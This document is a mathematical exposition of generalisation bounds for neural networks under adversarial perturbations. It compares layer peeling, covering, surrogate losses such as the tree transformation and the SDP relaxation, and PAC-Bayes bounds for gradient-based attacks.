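By the end of 2017, the two established ways to bound the Rademacher complexity of a deep network on unperturbed data were layer peeling, which removes the layers one at a time, and layerwise covering, which approximates them one at a time. Both proofs keep a layer's inputs fixed while dealing with that layer's weights. This isn't possible under attack, because the adversary picks each input after seeing all the weights.

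Consider a network with l layers and one output, f(x) = W_l ρ(W_{l−1} ρ(… ρ(W₁x))), where ρ is the ReLU. Let h_j(x) be the output of layer j after its ReLU, with h₀(x) = x, so that f(x) = W_l h_{l−1}(x). All n training inputs have Euclidean length at most B. The contraction inequality replaces the ramp loss with a factor of 1/γ, so it is enough to bound the complexity of the scores or, under attack, of the smallest margins.

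### Peeling off one layer at a time

Layer peeling comes from Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*. Suppose each matrix W_j has Frobenius norm at most M_j. The last layer is linear in the features below it, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) = W_l · Σᵢ σᵢ h_{l−1}(xᵢ) ≤ M_l · ‖Σᵢ σᵢ h_{l−1}(xᵢ)‖.

The next step removes a ReLU and another matrix. The squared length on the right is a sum over the units of layer l−1, and each unit contributes in proportion to the squared length of its row in W_{l−1}. The Frobenius norm limits the total of these squared lengths, so the sum is largest when one unit has the whole allowance. This leaves the absolute value of a single sum, from which the contraction inequality removes the ReLU. The absolute value costs a factor of 2, because the sum may be large in either direction. Hence

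E sup ‖Σᵢ σᵢ h_{l−1}(xᵢ)‖ ≤ 2M_{l−1} · E sup ‖Σᵢ σᵢ h_{l−2}(xᵢ)‖.

The same examples xᵢ appear on both sides, and this is the step that treats the inputs as fixed. It reduces a network with l layers to one with l−1 layers on the same data, so it can be repeated down to the input. There the remaining average is at most B√n, and the result is

Rad ≤ 2^(l−1) · M₁⋯M_l · B/√n.

The Frobenius-norm bound does not depend on the width of the layers. Neyshabur and colleagues study a family of norms, and the Frobenius norm is a borderline case for avoiding this dependence. If we limit only the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights, the bound gains a factor of √width per layer, and they show that some dependence on width is then unavoidable.

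The factor 2^(l−1) is avoidable, however. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, consider a network whose layers after the first each contain one unit with a positive weight. However deep it is, it computes the ReLU of a linear function, so only the product of its weights should matter. They remove the exponential factor by peeling inside an exponential. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

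n · Rad ≤ (1/λ) · log E sup exp(λ Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)).

Each peeling step still doubles the expectation, but the logarithm turns 2^l into l·log 2. With the best choice of λ, the bound becomes

Rad ≤ (√(2·log 2·l) + 1) · M₁⋯M_l · B/√n.

For 19 layers, the first factor is about 6.1, compared with 262,144 for 2^(l−1). For two layers, the older bound is slightly better, with a factor of 2 rather than 2.7.

The bound still contains the product of norms, which is at least 2^l if each of the l layers has a Frobenius norm of at least 2. Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend explicitly on l, but under suitable limits on the norms it shrinks roughly like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a width-independent bound that uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer and spectral norms for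 the others.

### Covering one layer at a time

Frobenius norms are large for wide matrices. The 512 × 512 matrix from the earlier table has spectral norm 1 but Frobenius norm 22.6, and the bound for a deep network multiplies the Frobenius norms of all its layers. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) proves a bound whose product contains only spectral norms.

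The first step covers a single layer. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the n inputs to the layer, and suppose the lengths of the rows of W add up to at most b. (This is the (2,1) norm of the transposed matrix.) Then the logarithm of the number of matrices needed to approximate every product WX to within ζ in Frobenius norm is at most about

b²‖X‖_F² · log(2m²)/ζ²,

where m is the largest layer width, counting the input as a layer. The number of weights enters only through the logarithm, whereas for a grid of weights the same quantity grows in proportion to it. The saving comes from Maurey's sparsification lemma, and it depends on knowing X. A member of the cover has to resemble W only in its effect on X.

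The second step joins the layers. Suppose the proof has already replaced layers 1 to j−1 by members of their covers, so that the training inputs produce approximate features Ĥ_{j−1} instead of the true features H_{j−1}. It then builds a cover for layer j around the matrix Ĥ_{j−1}. If W_j has spectral norm at most s_j, the errors satisfy

‖H_j − Ĥ_j‖ ≤ s_j · ‖H_{j−1} − Ĥ_{j−1}‖ + ζ_j.

The first term is the error from earlier layers, which W_j multiplies by at most s_j. The second is the error from the new cover. The ReLU increases neither term. The inputs to each layer are again fixed, because the earlier choices determine Ĥ_{j−1} before we cover W_j.

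The cover of the whole network has as many members as the product of the sizes of the layer covers, so the logarithms add. The remaining choice is how to divide the permitted error ζ among the layers. The cost of layer j is proportional to (b_j/s_j)² divided by the square of its share, and the total is smallest when the shares are proportional to (b_j/s_j)^(2/3). This gives

log N(ζ) ≤ (‖X‖_F² · log(2m²)/ζ²) · (s₁⋯s_l)² · (Σ_j (b_j/s_j)^(2/3))³,

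where X now contains the training inputs themselves.

The third step is Dudley's integral. In the form that Yin and colleagues quote, the result is

Rad ≤ 4/n^(3/2) + 26·log(n)·log(2m) · (‖X‖_F/n) · s₁⋯s_l · (Σ_j (b_j/s_j)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Neither bound is always better, but the covering bound is smaller when the network is both wide and deep. For a network with nine copies of the 512 × 512 matrix and a final row of length 1, and with 50,000 examples, the improved peeling bound is about 7 × 10¹² and the covering bound about 3 × 10⁷, in units of B/√n. With two copies instead of nine, the peeling bound is about 1,600 and the covering bound about 3 × 10⁶, mostly because of its constant and logarithms.

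Bartlett and colleagues also compared their measure with the results of training AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and with random ones. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the difference between test and training error, except that it kept growing after the difference had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth.

### Inputs that depend on every layer

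Let x\*ᵢ(f) be a worst input for f in B(xᵢ). Peeling the smallest margins starts from Σᵢ σᵢyᵢ f(x\*ᵢ(f)), and the Cauchy–Schwarz step still removes W_l as a factor. But the expression still depends on W_l, because W_l helps determine x\*ᵢ(f). Xiao and colleagues show where the chain of inequalities breaks. After one step, the features of the first l−1 layers are evaluated at the worst inputs for the full l-layer network. The ARC of the (l−1)-layer network uses that network's own worst inputs, which are generally different. A bound for l−1 layers therefore does not yield one for l layers.

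One can instead keep the points x\*ᵢ(f) and continue peeling, because each inequality also holds for inputs that vary with f. This leads to

2^(l−1) · M₁⋯M_l · (1/n) · E sup over f of ‖Σᵢ σᵢyᵢ x\*ᵢ(f)‖.

For linear classifiers, adversarial perturbations do not stop the bound from shrinking as the number of examples n increases. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the perturbation of example i is −yᵢε·sgn(w), so the perturbations add a vector of length at most ε√d·|Σᵢσᵢ| to the Rademacher sum. This length grows like √n. For a deep network, the perturbations may point in different directions for different examples. If, for every pattern of signs σᵢ, the class contains a network whose perturbations line up with that pattern, the sum grows like n and the bound stops shrinking. Limiting the weight norms does not prevent this, because halving all the weights in a layer does not change the worst-case inputs.

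The layerwise covering argument fails for a related reason. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2024) finds that only one of the argument's three steps, Dudley's integral, carries over to the robust loss.

The first step fails even for one layer. Suppose the only training input is (1, 0), with label +1. A cover built for this input can replace w = (0.5, 10) with w = (0.5, 0), because both give a score of 0.5. If the adversary can move each coordinate by 0.1, the smallest margin is −0.55 for w = (0.5, 10) and 0.45 for w = (0.5, 0), so a cover that was exact on the original input is now off by 1.

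The second step uses the features Ĥ_{j−1} to build the cover for layer j, but under attack those features also depend on layers j to l, which have not been covered yet. Comparing two complete networks is also a problem. On unperturbed data, both networks are evaluated at the same input xᵢ, but under attack f is evaluated at x\*ᵢ(f) and f′ at x\*ᵢ(f′), and these inputs can be far apart even when the weights are close.

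### An attacked point that jumps

A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. Let x = 0 and y = +1, let the adversary choose any x′ with |x′| ≤ 1, and let

f(x′) = −(a·ReLU(x′) + b·ReLU(−x′)), with a, b > 0.

The score falls from 0 to −a as x′ moves from 0 to +1, and from 0 to −b as x′ moves from 0 to −1. The smallest margin is therefore −max(a, b). The worst input is +1 if a > b, −1 if a < b, and either one if a = b.

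When b is fixed at 1 and a rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the worst input jumps from −1 to +1, and the hidden features at the worst input jump from (0, 1) to (1, 0), a distance of 1.41. Only an output weight has changed, so at any common input the two networks would have identical hidden features, and the error passed on from the first layer would be 0. Because the networks are compared at different worst inputs, that error is instead 1.41, which is too large a starting value for the inequality that links one layer's error to the next.

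The example also shows the problem with peeling. The first hidden unit is largest at +1 and the second at −1. The output weights determine which of these inputs is worse for the network, so an attack on the first layer alone cannot identify it.

Yet the smallest margin moved only from −1 to −1.01. In general, max(a, b) changes by no more than the larger of the changes in a and b, so a finite grid of values for a and b covers the robust values, although no grid keeps the attacked points close together. The later proofs for deep networks use this stability by comparing both networks at one intermediate adversarial example. Here that input is +1, where the scores differ by 0.02, more than the robust values do. The margin in this example is never positive, so the ramp loss is always 1, but adding 2 to the score makes the margins positive without affecting the argument.

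### A cost that no proof can remove

The failure of these two proofs does not show that ARC is large, only that a bound needs a different argument. To show that an attack really makes the complexity of networks larger, one needs a lower bound. Yin and colleagues proved one for ℓ∞ attacks on the class of ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r. For some constant c > 0, the complexity of the smallest margins is at least

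c·r·(‖X‖_F/n + ε·√(d/n)).

The proof uses the fact that the class contains linear classifiers. A ReLU network can compute ⟨w, x⟩ as ReLU(⟨w, x⟩) − ReLU(−⟨w, x⟩). The first layer has rows w and −w, any middle layers pass both values on unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first. The first and last matrices have spectral norms √2·‖w‖₂ and √2, so the product of the norms is 2‖w‖₂, and the class contains every linear function with ‖w‖₂ ≤ r/2. A supremum over a larger class cannot be smaller, so the lower bound that the two-sided theorem gives for these linear functions also holds for the network class.

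Yin and colleagues contrast the factor √d with the logarithmic dependence on dimension in the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues. The two results concern different classes, because the covering bound also requires limits on (2,1) norms. Golowich and colleagues proved that with limits on spectral norms alone, even the ordinary Rademacher complexity can contain a factor of √width. The contrast still holds under the (2,1) limits, because the matrices that reproduce a linear function have at most two nonzero rows and therefore small (2,1) norms. A limit on the ℓ1 norm of the first layer would exclude most of these linear functions, and an ℓ1 limit also removed the factor √d for linear classifiers.

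For images, though, the extra term is modest. If the pixels have a root mean square value of v, an image has length v√d, and the first term in the bracket is v·√(d/n). The attack term contains the same √d, so its ratio to the first term is ε/v. With v = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, the attack adds about 6%. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues report a gap of 10.45 percentage points on unperturbed images after ordinary training, compared with the robust gap of about 59 points after adversarial training. The lower bound shows that some extra complexity is unavoidable, but at equal r it does not explain most of that difference.

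Xiao and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for networks with limited Frobenius norms, proportional to (B + ε)·M₁⋯M_l/√n. It holds for a specially chosen dataset and activation function (the identity, which makes the network linear). The bound does not depend on width, and it depends on depth only through the product of norms, so it does not settle whether robust bounds must contain additional width or depth factors.

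### Classes with no general bound

No theorem can bound ARC by a function of the ordinary complexity for every class of classifiers. This follows from a construction by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. The construction concerns the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way.

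Let x₁, …, xₙ be points whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For each string of n bits, define one classifier that labels a single point −1 in the perturbation set of each xᵢ whose bit is 1, and labels everything else +1. None of these −1 points is an original xᵢ, and no two classifiers share one. With n = 2, the classifier for 10 has one −1 point near x₁, the classifier for 01 has one near x₂, the classifier for 11 has a new one near each, and the classifier for 00 has none.

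This class has VC dimension at most 1. Labeling two points in every possible way would require one classifier that labels both −1 and another that labels the first −1 and the second +1. Two classifiers would then label the first point −1, which the construction rules out. But if every xᵢ has the correct label +1, the adversary can force an error at xᵢ exactly when bit i is 1, so the robust losses take every pattern of zeros and ones on the n points. The robust loss class therefore has VC dimension at least n.

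All the classifiers agree on the unperturbed points in this sample, so the ordinary Rademacher complexity is 0, while the adversarial Rademacher complexity (ARC) reaches its maximum of 1/2.

Each perturbation set in the construction contains 2^(n−1) exceptional points, so if the adversary has only k options for each input, n can be at most 1 + log₂k. This fits a theorem of Attias and colleagues for finite perturbation sets, in which the number of examples needed grows with log k.

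The result also relies on classifiers that change their answer at isolated points. A network with bounded weights cannot do this with a fixed margin, because its score changes only gradually with the input. The result therefore does not rule out bounds for such networks, but it means that a proof has to use some property of the networks besides their ordinary complexity, such as how their scores vary with the weights.

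### Learning without a bound on every member

A large ARC rules out a useful bound that holds for every classifier in the class at once, but a learner may not need one. Montasser and colleagues distinguish proper learners, which must choose a classifier from the class, from improper ones, which may combine several. For any sample size, they construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 where every proper learner has robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 on some distribution, even though a classifier in the class has no robust error on that distribution. Joining these classes, one for each sample size, gives a single class that no proper learner can robustly learn with any amount of data. Adversarial training is a proper method, even with an exact attack.

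Improper learners can succeed on every class with finite VC dimension V. The 2019 paper proved this with a complicated algorithm whose guarantee could require a number of examples exponential in V. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced the number to one proportional to V with a much simpler method. The method repeatedly truncates the training data at a random length, draws a sample with replacement from what is left, and finds a classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on that sample. It then predicts by majority vote of these classifiers. If some member of the class has no robust error, the vote has robust error of order (V + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

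Voting helps because the classifiers err at different points. Each one may err somewhere near many test inputs, so its robust error need not go to zero. But for a typical test input, any particular perturbation fools only a small fraction of the classifiers, of order V/n up to logarithms. In the extreme case of the bit-string construction, no two classifiers err at the same point, so a vote among three different ones labels every point +1.

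The method may need many classifiers, whereas a vote among three is enough in ordinary learning. The number needed grows with the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers exchanged. For a class of VC dimension V, it can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1. Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner that trains fewer classifiers than the dual VC dimension can fail no matter how much data it has.

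For large networks, the VC guarantee is usually vacuous. Neyshabur and colleagues note that the VC dimension V of a network with hard-threshold units is roughly its number of weights, and that V can be higher with continuous activations. Modern networks often have more weights than the number of training examples n, which makes V/n greater than 1.

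## Replacing the robust loss by a computable upper bound

When they moved from linear classifiers to networks, Khim and Loh, as well as Yin and colleagues, bounded the complexity of a surrogate loss instead of the robust loss. Their surrogates contain no maximum over inputs and are at least as large as the robust loss for every example and every choice of weights. If such a surrogate is small on new data, the robust loss is therefore small too. The loss under a single attack doesn't give this guarantee, because the attack can miss the worst input and the loss can then be smaller than the robust loss.

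### A separate attack on every path

Khim and Loh use what they call the tree transformation. In a two-class network with one output, a path runs from a first-layer unit through one unit in each later hidden layer to the output. The real adversary must choose one perturbation for the whole network, but the transformation lets it choose a separate one for each path, which makes each choice easy.

Suppose the correct label is y = +1, so the adversary wants a low score. The score is a sum of terms b·ReLU(u), one for each unit in the last hidden layer, where u is the unit's input and b its output weight. The minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima, so minimising each term separately gives a lower bound on the score. The ReLU never decreases, so a term is smallest where u is smallest if b is positive, and where u is largest if b is negative. Each u is itself a sum over the units one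 layer down, so the same step applies again, until only the first layer is left. There the input to a unit with weights w is linear in x′, and its extremes under an ℓ∞ attack are ⟨w, x⟩ ± ε‖w‖₁. The transformed score Tf(x, y) is therefore the output of the network after replacing, on each path,

⟨w, x⟩ by ⟨w, x⟩ − y·s·ε‖w‖₁,

where s is the product of the signs of the weights on the path above the first layer. The transformed margin y·Tf(x, y) is never larger than the smallest margin over B(x), so its ramp loss is never smaller than the robust margin loss.

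The upper bound is loose only because it replaces the minimum of a sum with the sum of the minima. An example is the two-path network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x = 1, y = +1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 1. For positive inputs f(x) = x, so the smallest margin is 0.9, reached at the input 0.9. The tree transformation moves the first path's input to 0.9 and the second's to 1.1, which gives a margin of 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7. The robust loss is 0.1 and the surrogate is 0.3. If the output weights are 101 and −100 instead of 2 and −1, the function and its robust loss stay the same, but the transformed margin is −19.1 and the surrogate is 1.

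The slack can also grow with depth. Suppose each input to a layer with the earlier 512 × 512 matrix, whose entries are ±1/√512, can move independently by up to r. An output can then move by up to 22.6r, the ℓ1 norm of a row times r. After three such layers, the transformation can allow a range of about 11,600r. But a real perturbation of up to r in each coordinate has Euclidean length at most 22.6r, and neither the matrices nor the ReLUs can lengthen it, so no unit at any depth moves by more than 22.6r.

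A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 134 million paths. Khim and Loh say that computing a perturbation for each one is prohibitive in large networks, and suggest restricting the signs of the weights to reduce the number. But the part of the path above the first layer affects the shift only through the sign s, so it is enough to compute a lower and an upper value for each unit. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. The calculation, known as interval bound propagation, is a common way to certify networks.

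### Peeling the transformed network

The transformation makes layer peeling possible. On a given path, the attack shifts the first-layer input of example i by −yᵢ·s·ε‖w‖₁, which depends on the example only through its label. The shifts therefore contribute ε‖w‖₁ times a single random sum, Σᵢ σᵢyᵢ, as they do for a linear classifier. The weights above the first layer affect only the sign of this contribution, which an absolute value removes.

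The rest of the proof follows Golowich and colleagues' peeling inside an exponential. Let A be the product, over all layers after the first, of the largest ℓ1 norm of any row. Let M₂ bound the Frobenius norm of the first matrix and M₁ the ℓ1 norm of each of its rows. For l layers and inputs of Euclidean length at most B, the complexity of the transformed scores is at most

A·(M₂B + εM₁)·(√(2·log 2·(l − 1)) + 1)/√n.

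With one layer, this bound matches the linear bound except for a factor of 2 in the attack term. Neither the dimension nor the width appears explicitly, but both can enter through the norms. For the 512 × 512 matrix above, the largest row norm is 22.6, the same as its Frobenius norm, so A grows as quickly with depth as the product in the ordinary peeling bound.

Khim and Loh also bound the training term for the cross-entropy loss, which they cap at 1 in the proof. The transformed loss is at most the ordinary loss plus εM₁A times the probability that the transformed network assigns to the wrong label. In the toy example with weights 2 and −1, the ordinary loss is 0.313, the transformed loss is 0.403 and the upper bound is 0.413. The added term shrinks as the transformed network assigns more probability to the correct label.

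For several classes, the transformation acts on each score separately, lowering the score of the correct class y and raising all the others. This loosens the upper bound even for linear classifiers. The correct class's lead over class k falls by ε(‖w_y‖₁ + ‖w_k‖₁) instead of ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁, so weights that the two classes share count twice instead of cancelling. For a 1-Lipschitz loss, the complexity term in the risk bound also gains a factor of 4K/γ over the two-class version.

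### The semidefinite surrogate

Yin and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units under an ℓ∞ attack. They adapt a relaxation from *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). This relaxation bounds how steep the network can be, whereas the tree transformation splits the network into paths.

Write one class score as Σⱼ vⱼ·ReLU(⟨wⱼ, x⟩). An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes it by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient. The gradient is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the units that are on. Finding which sets of units can be on together is hard, so the relaxation allows every set, whether or not any input produces it. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is its largest inner product with a vector t of signs, so the remaining problem is to maximise

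Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ⟨wⱼ, t⟩ over sⱼ in {0, 1} and tₖ in {−1, +1}.

The maximum is still over exponentially many cases. Setting sⱼ = (1 + rⱼ)/2 turns all the unknowns into signs, and the objective then depends only on products of pairs of entries of the vector z = (1, t, r). These products form the matrix P = zzᵀ, which is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has ones on its diagonal. The last step is to maximize over all positive semidefinite matrices whose diagonal entries are at most 1. Enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum, and the new problem is a semidefinite program (SDP), which is solvable in polynomial time.

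Yin and colleagues print a coefficient matrix that wrongly pairs the constant 1 with r instead of t. Their matrix gives a limit of ε on the change in ReLU(x₁ − x₂), but an attack at (1, 0) can raise this function by 2ε. The version described here gives a limit of 2ε, and their margin bound holds for it unchanged.

Let S be the largest value of the program over the K class scores. The correct score can fall by at most εS and any rival can rise by at most εS, so the surrogate loss is

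φ(M(f(x), y) − 2εS).

The penalty 2εS depends on the weights but not on the input. Every example loses the same amount of margin, as in the two-class linear case, and the complexity splits into an ordinary part and a penalty part. If the entries of the first matrix have absolute values that add up to at most b₁, and the rows of the second have Euclidean lengths that add up to at most b₂, then S is at most b₁b₂ and

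complexity of the surrogate ≤ (1/γ)·(complexity of the ordinary margins + 2εb₁b₂/√n).

Yin and colleagues bound the ordinary part with the covering result of Bartlett and colleagues, which depends only logarithmically on the dimension. The probability that an adversary can force an error on a new example is then at most the fraction of training examples with an unperturbed margin of γ + 2εS or less, plus twice this complexity and the usual confidence term. The printed theorem again omits this factor of two. The attack term has no explicit factor of d when b₁ is fixed, so they suggest limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights to improve robust generalisation.

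However, b₁ sums the absolute values of all the first-layer weights. If a network has 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten classes, with perpendicular rows of length 1 in both matrices and first-layer weights of ±1/28, then b₁ = 2,800 and b₂ = 10. With ε = 0.1 and n = 60,000, the attack term is about 23/γ, while images of length 10 cannot have margins above about 14. The theorem gives no information for this network, mainly because the ordinary part of the bound is about 575,000/γ.

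### Neither surrogate is always tighter

On the two-path network with weights 2 and −1, the SDP surrogate comes closer to the true margin than the tree transformation does. With the score f split into class scores f/2 and −f/2, the steepest activation pattern that the relaxation allows has the first unit on and the second off, which gives S = 1. No input can produce this pattern. The surrogate margin is 0.8, compared with 0.7 from the tree transformation and a true value of 0.9.

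Khim and Loh give an example in the other direction, a network with two hidden units whose weights are (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30). Its three class scores are 1, −a and −b times the sum of the two units, with 0 < a < b. At an input (c, c, c) with c > ε and correct class 1, the same perturbation is worst on every path, so the tree transformation is exact and the margin falls by 66(1 + a)ε. With a = 0.5 and b = 2 this is 99ε, while the SDP surrogate deducts 264ε. The third class has the lowest score and so never determines the margin, but it has the largest output weights, which set the SDP penalty for every class.

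They reuse this network with a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 to argue that the SDP surrogate can also be tighter. Their calculation uses the third class's penalty, although the first class now has the larger one, and gets a surrogate below the true robust loss. The general claim still holds, as the two-path network shows.

### A certificate for robust error

Both papers arrive at a chain of the same form:

robust risk ≤ surrogate risk ≤ average surrogate loss on the training data + 2·(complexity of the surrogate) + 3·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

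Khim and Loh state the first relation as an equality in their corollary for networks, but their proposition supports only the inequality. The chain bounds the robust error on new data by quantities that one can compute from the training set and the weights. It does not bound the robust generalisation gap in the same way, because subtracting the robust training loss from both ends leaves an extra term on the right. This term is the amount by which the surrogate exceeds the robust loss on the training data, and neither theorem bounds it.

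For example, suppose a network has a robust training loss of 0.05 and a surrogate training loss of 0.60, and the last two terms of the chain add up to 0.10. The robust risk is then at most 0.70. The surrogate loss can rise by at most 0.10 between training and new data, but the robust loss could rise by as much as 0.65.

A small complexity for the surrogate does not imply a small ARC either. For example, the constant 1 is a valid surrogate because no ramp loss exceeds it, and its complexity is 0, but it gives only the trivial bound that the robust risk is at most 1. In Khim and Loh's network bound, the attack adds only a small term to the complexity of the transformed networks, but the robust losses of the original networks could have a much larger complexity. This weakens their conclusion that generalisation under attack should not be "impossibly difficult".

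Xiao and colleagues object that the bounds for both surrogates do not describe the gap between robust training and test performance, which the theory set out to explain, and that the training term is not the quantity that adversarial training minimises. A network can fit its PGD examples almost perfectly and still have a surrogate loss near 1 on the same images. The convolutional network that Yin and colleagues trained on MNIST does not test their surrogate theorem, because the theorem covers only one hidden layer and does not bound a gap measured under PGD. For one hidden layer, the covering bound of Awasthi and colleagues applies to the robust loss itself, so it does bound the gap, although it grows with the number of weights.

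The second objection is much weaker if one trains on the surrogate, as Khim and Loh propose. The first matters less to someone who only wants to know how often an adversary could fool a given classifier. For that purpose, a surrogate has an advantage over the robust loss, which PGD can underestimate. Every term in the surrogate bound is computable, so the final number is a guarantee that holds with the stated probability, provided the norm limits and γ are fixed in advance.

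A user with spare data can get a certificate without Rademacher complexity. For one fixed network and 10,000 new images, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with 99% probability, the expected surrogate loss is at most 0.015 above its average on those images. For networks of realistic size, this is far tighter than the norm-based bounds. The only other looseness comes from using the surrogate in place of the robust loss. However, this certificate does not explain why the robust loss is so much higher on new data than on the training set, which a bound on ARC is meant to do.

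## Bounding the loss against one attack

The surrogates above replace the robust loss with an upper bound. Another approach replaces the maximum over B(x) with the loss at a single input, which an attack computes by a fixed rule. Let A(x) be the input that the attack produces from x for a given network f. The single-attack loss is the ramp loss at that input, φ(M(f(A(x)), y)). Running the attack gives this loss for a network of any depth. A(x) still depends on the weights, but through an explicit formula that a proof can use. However, most of the proofs require the gradient that the attack follows to be bounded away from zero.

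### Attacks that follow a gradient

The attacks in this section use the gradient g of a training loss J, usually the cross-entropy, with respect to the input. The ramp loss would not work because it is flat for margins above γ or below 0, where its zero gradient gives the attack no direction. The theorems therefore use J to choose the perturbation and the margin to measure its effect.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) treat three attacks in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*. One is the fast gradient method (FGM), which replaces the loss J near x with its linear approximation and chooses the perturbation of size at most ε that increases the approximation most. If g is the gradient of J at x, this perturbation is ε·g/‖g‖₂ when size is measured in the Euclidean norm and ε·sgn(g) when it is measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ version is called the fast gradient sign method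 (FGSM). For g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the Euclidean version adds (0.06, −0.08) and FGSM adds (0.1, −0.1).

The projected gradient method (PGM), also known as PGD, is an iterative attack. Here it takes r steps of length α, each in the steepest direction at the current point.

The third attack comes from Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM), a training method by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. The attack penalises the length of the perturbation δ instead of setting a fixed limit on it, and maximises J(x + δ) − (λ/2)‖δ‖₂². If the gradient of J changes more slowly than λ per unit of distance, this objective is concave, so gradient ascent finds its maximum.

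### How a tiny change of weights reverses the attack

Suppose the input has one coordinate and ε = 0.1. One network has gradient 0.01 at x, and another, with almost the same weights, has gradient −0.01. FGM moves x up by 0.1 for the first network and down by 0.1 for the second, so the attacked inputs differ by 0.2 even though the gradients differ by only 0.02.

A lower bound on the gradient limits this effect. If g and g′ both have Euclidean norm at least κ, then

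‖ε·g/‖g‖ − ε·g′/‖g′‖‖ ≤ ε·‖g − g′‖/κ.

With κ = 0.01 the right side is 0.2, so the example attains the bound. For gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.02), the difference is again 0.02, but κ can be 1 and the attacked inputs are 0.002 apart. No such inequality holds without a positive κ, because gradients of κ and −κ move the inputs 2ε apart however small κ is.

The loss at the attacked input can also jump, as it does for J(x′) = a·x′ + 50·max(x′, 0)² at x = 0. When a = 0.01, FGM moves the input to 0.1, where J is 0.501. When a = −0.01, FGM moves it to −0.1, where J is 0.001. The maximum of J over [−0.1, 0.1], which the single-attack loss was meant to simplify, changes only from 0.501 to 0.499.

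The instability can also make the Rademacher complexity large. Suppose there are n training examples of this kind, and the class contains a network for every way of setting the n slopes to 0.01 or −0.01. Every network has zero loss on the unperturbed examples, so the ordinary complexity is 0. The worst-case losses are all 0.501 or 0.499, which gives a complexity of 0.001. But the FGM losses take every combination of 0.501 and 0.001 across the n examples, so their complexity is 0.25 for any n. A bound on the single-attack loss therefore needs a condition that excludes such classes.

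Besides having a lower bound, the gradient must change only slightly when the weights change slightly. ReLU networks lack this property. At x = (1, 1), a ReLU unit with weights (1.001, −1) has input 0.001, so it is on and its gradient has length about 1.4. With weights (0.999, −1), it is off and its gradient is zero. Farnia and colleagues therefore require an activation whose derivative is 1-Lipschitz. This allows the hyperbolic tangent and the exponential linear unit (ELU), a smooth relative of the ReLU, but not the ReLU. The paper also makes a similar assumption about the training loss.

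### A PAC-Bayesian bound with κ in the denominator

Farnia and colleagues used PAC-Bayes instead of Rademacher complexity. A PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average error of a network with randomly drawn weights, and the bound grows with the distance between the distribution of those weights and one fixed before seeing the data. To get a bound for a single trained network, researchers add random noise to its weights and show that the noise hardly changes its scores.

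That distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the noise on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation ξ, and the distribution fixed in advance is Gaussian with mean zero and the same standard deviation, the divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2ξ². The more noise a network tolerates, the smaller the bound. A network tolerates the noise if, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no score by more than γ/4 on any input.

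For a network with l layers and unperturbed inputs of Euclidean length at most B, let s_j be the spectral norm of W_j. Noise matrices U_j that are small relative to the weights change the scores by at most

e·B·s₁⋯s_l·Σ_j ‖U_j‖/s_j,

where ‖U_j‖ is a spectral norm. Under FGM, the noise also moves the attacked input. The inequality above limits that movement to ε/κ times the change in the gradient, and the network can stretch it by a factor of up to s₁⋯s_l.

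Combining the two effects gives the theorem. With high probability, the error under FGM on new data exceeds the fraction of training examples with an attacked margin of γ or less by at most a constant times

√( (B + ε)²·l²·m·log(lm)·Φ_FGM / (γ²n) ),

apart from a smaller confidence term. Here m is the width, and

Φ_FGM = (s₁⋯s_l)²·(1 + εQ/κ)²·Σ_j ‖W_j‖_F²/s_j², with Q = s₁⋯s_l·Σ_j s₁⋯s_j.

Q is an upper bound on how fast the gradient of J changes with the input. The factor 1 + εQ/κ enters the bound because the attack depends on the weights. When ε = 0, this factor equals 1 and the expression reduces to the bound that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved for unperturbed data.

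This factor is large even in favourable conditions. The gradient of J has length at most s₁⋯s_l, so κ cannot exceed that product. For CIFAR-10, Farnia and colleagues used Euclidean attacks with ε = 2.44, about 5% of the average length of an image. A five-layer network whose spectral norms are all 1 has Q = 5 and κ ≤ 1, so the factor is at least 13. If the norms are all 1.6, it is at least 63.

For PGM, the term εQ/κ in the theorem becomes (αQ/κ)·(1 + q + … + q^(r−1)), where q = 2αQ/κ. Farnia and colleagues ran r = 15 steps of length α = 2ε/15. With these settings, the five-layer network with norms of 1 and κ = 1 has q = 3.25, and the PGM term is about 35 million, compared with 12 for the FGM term.

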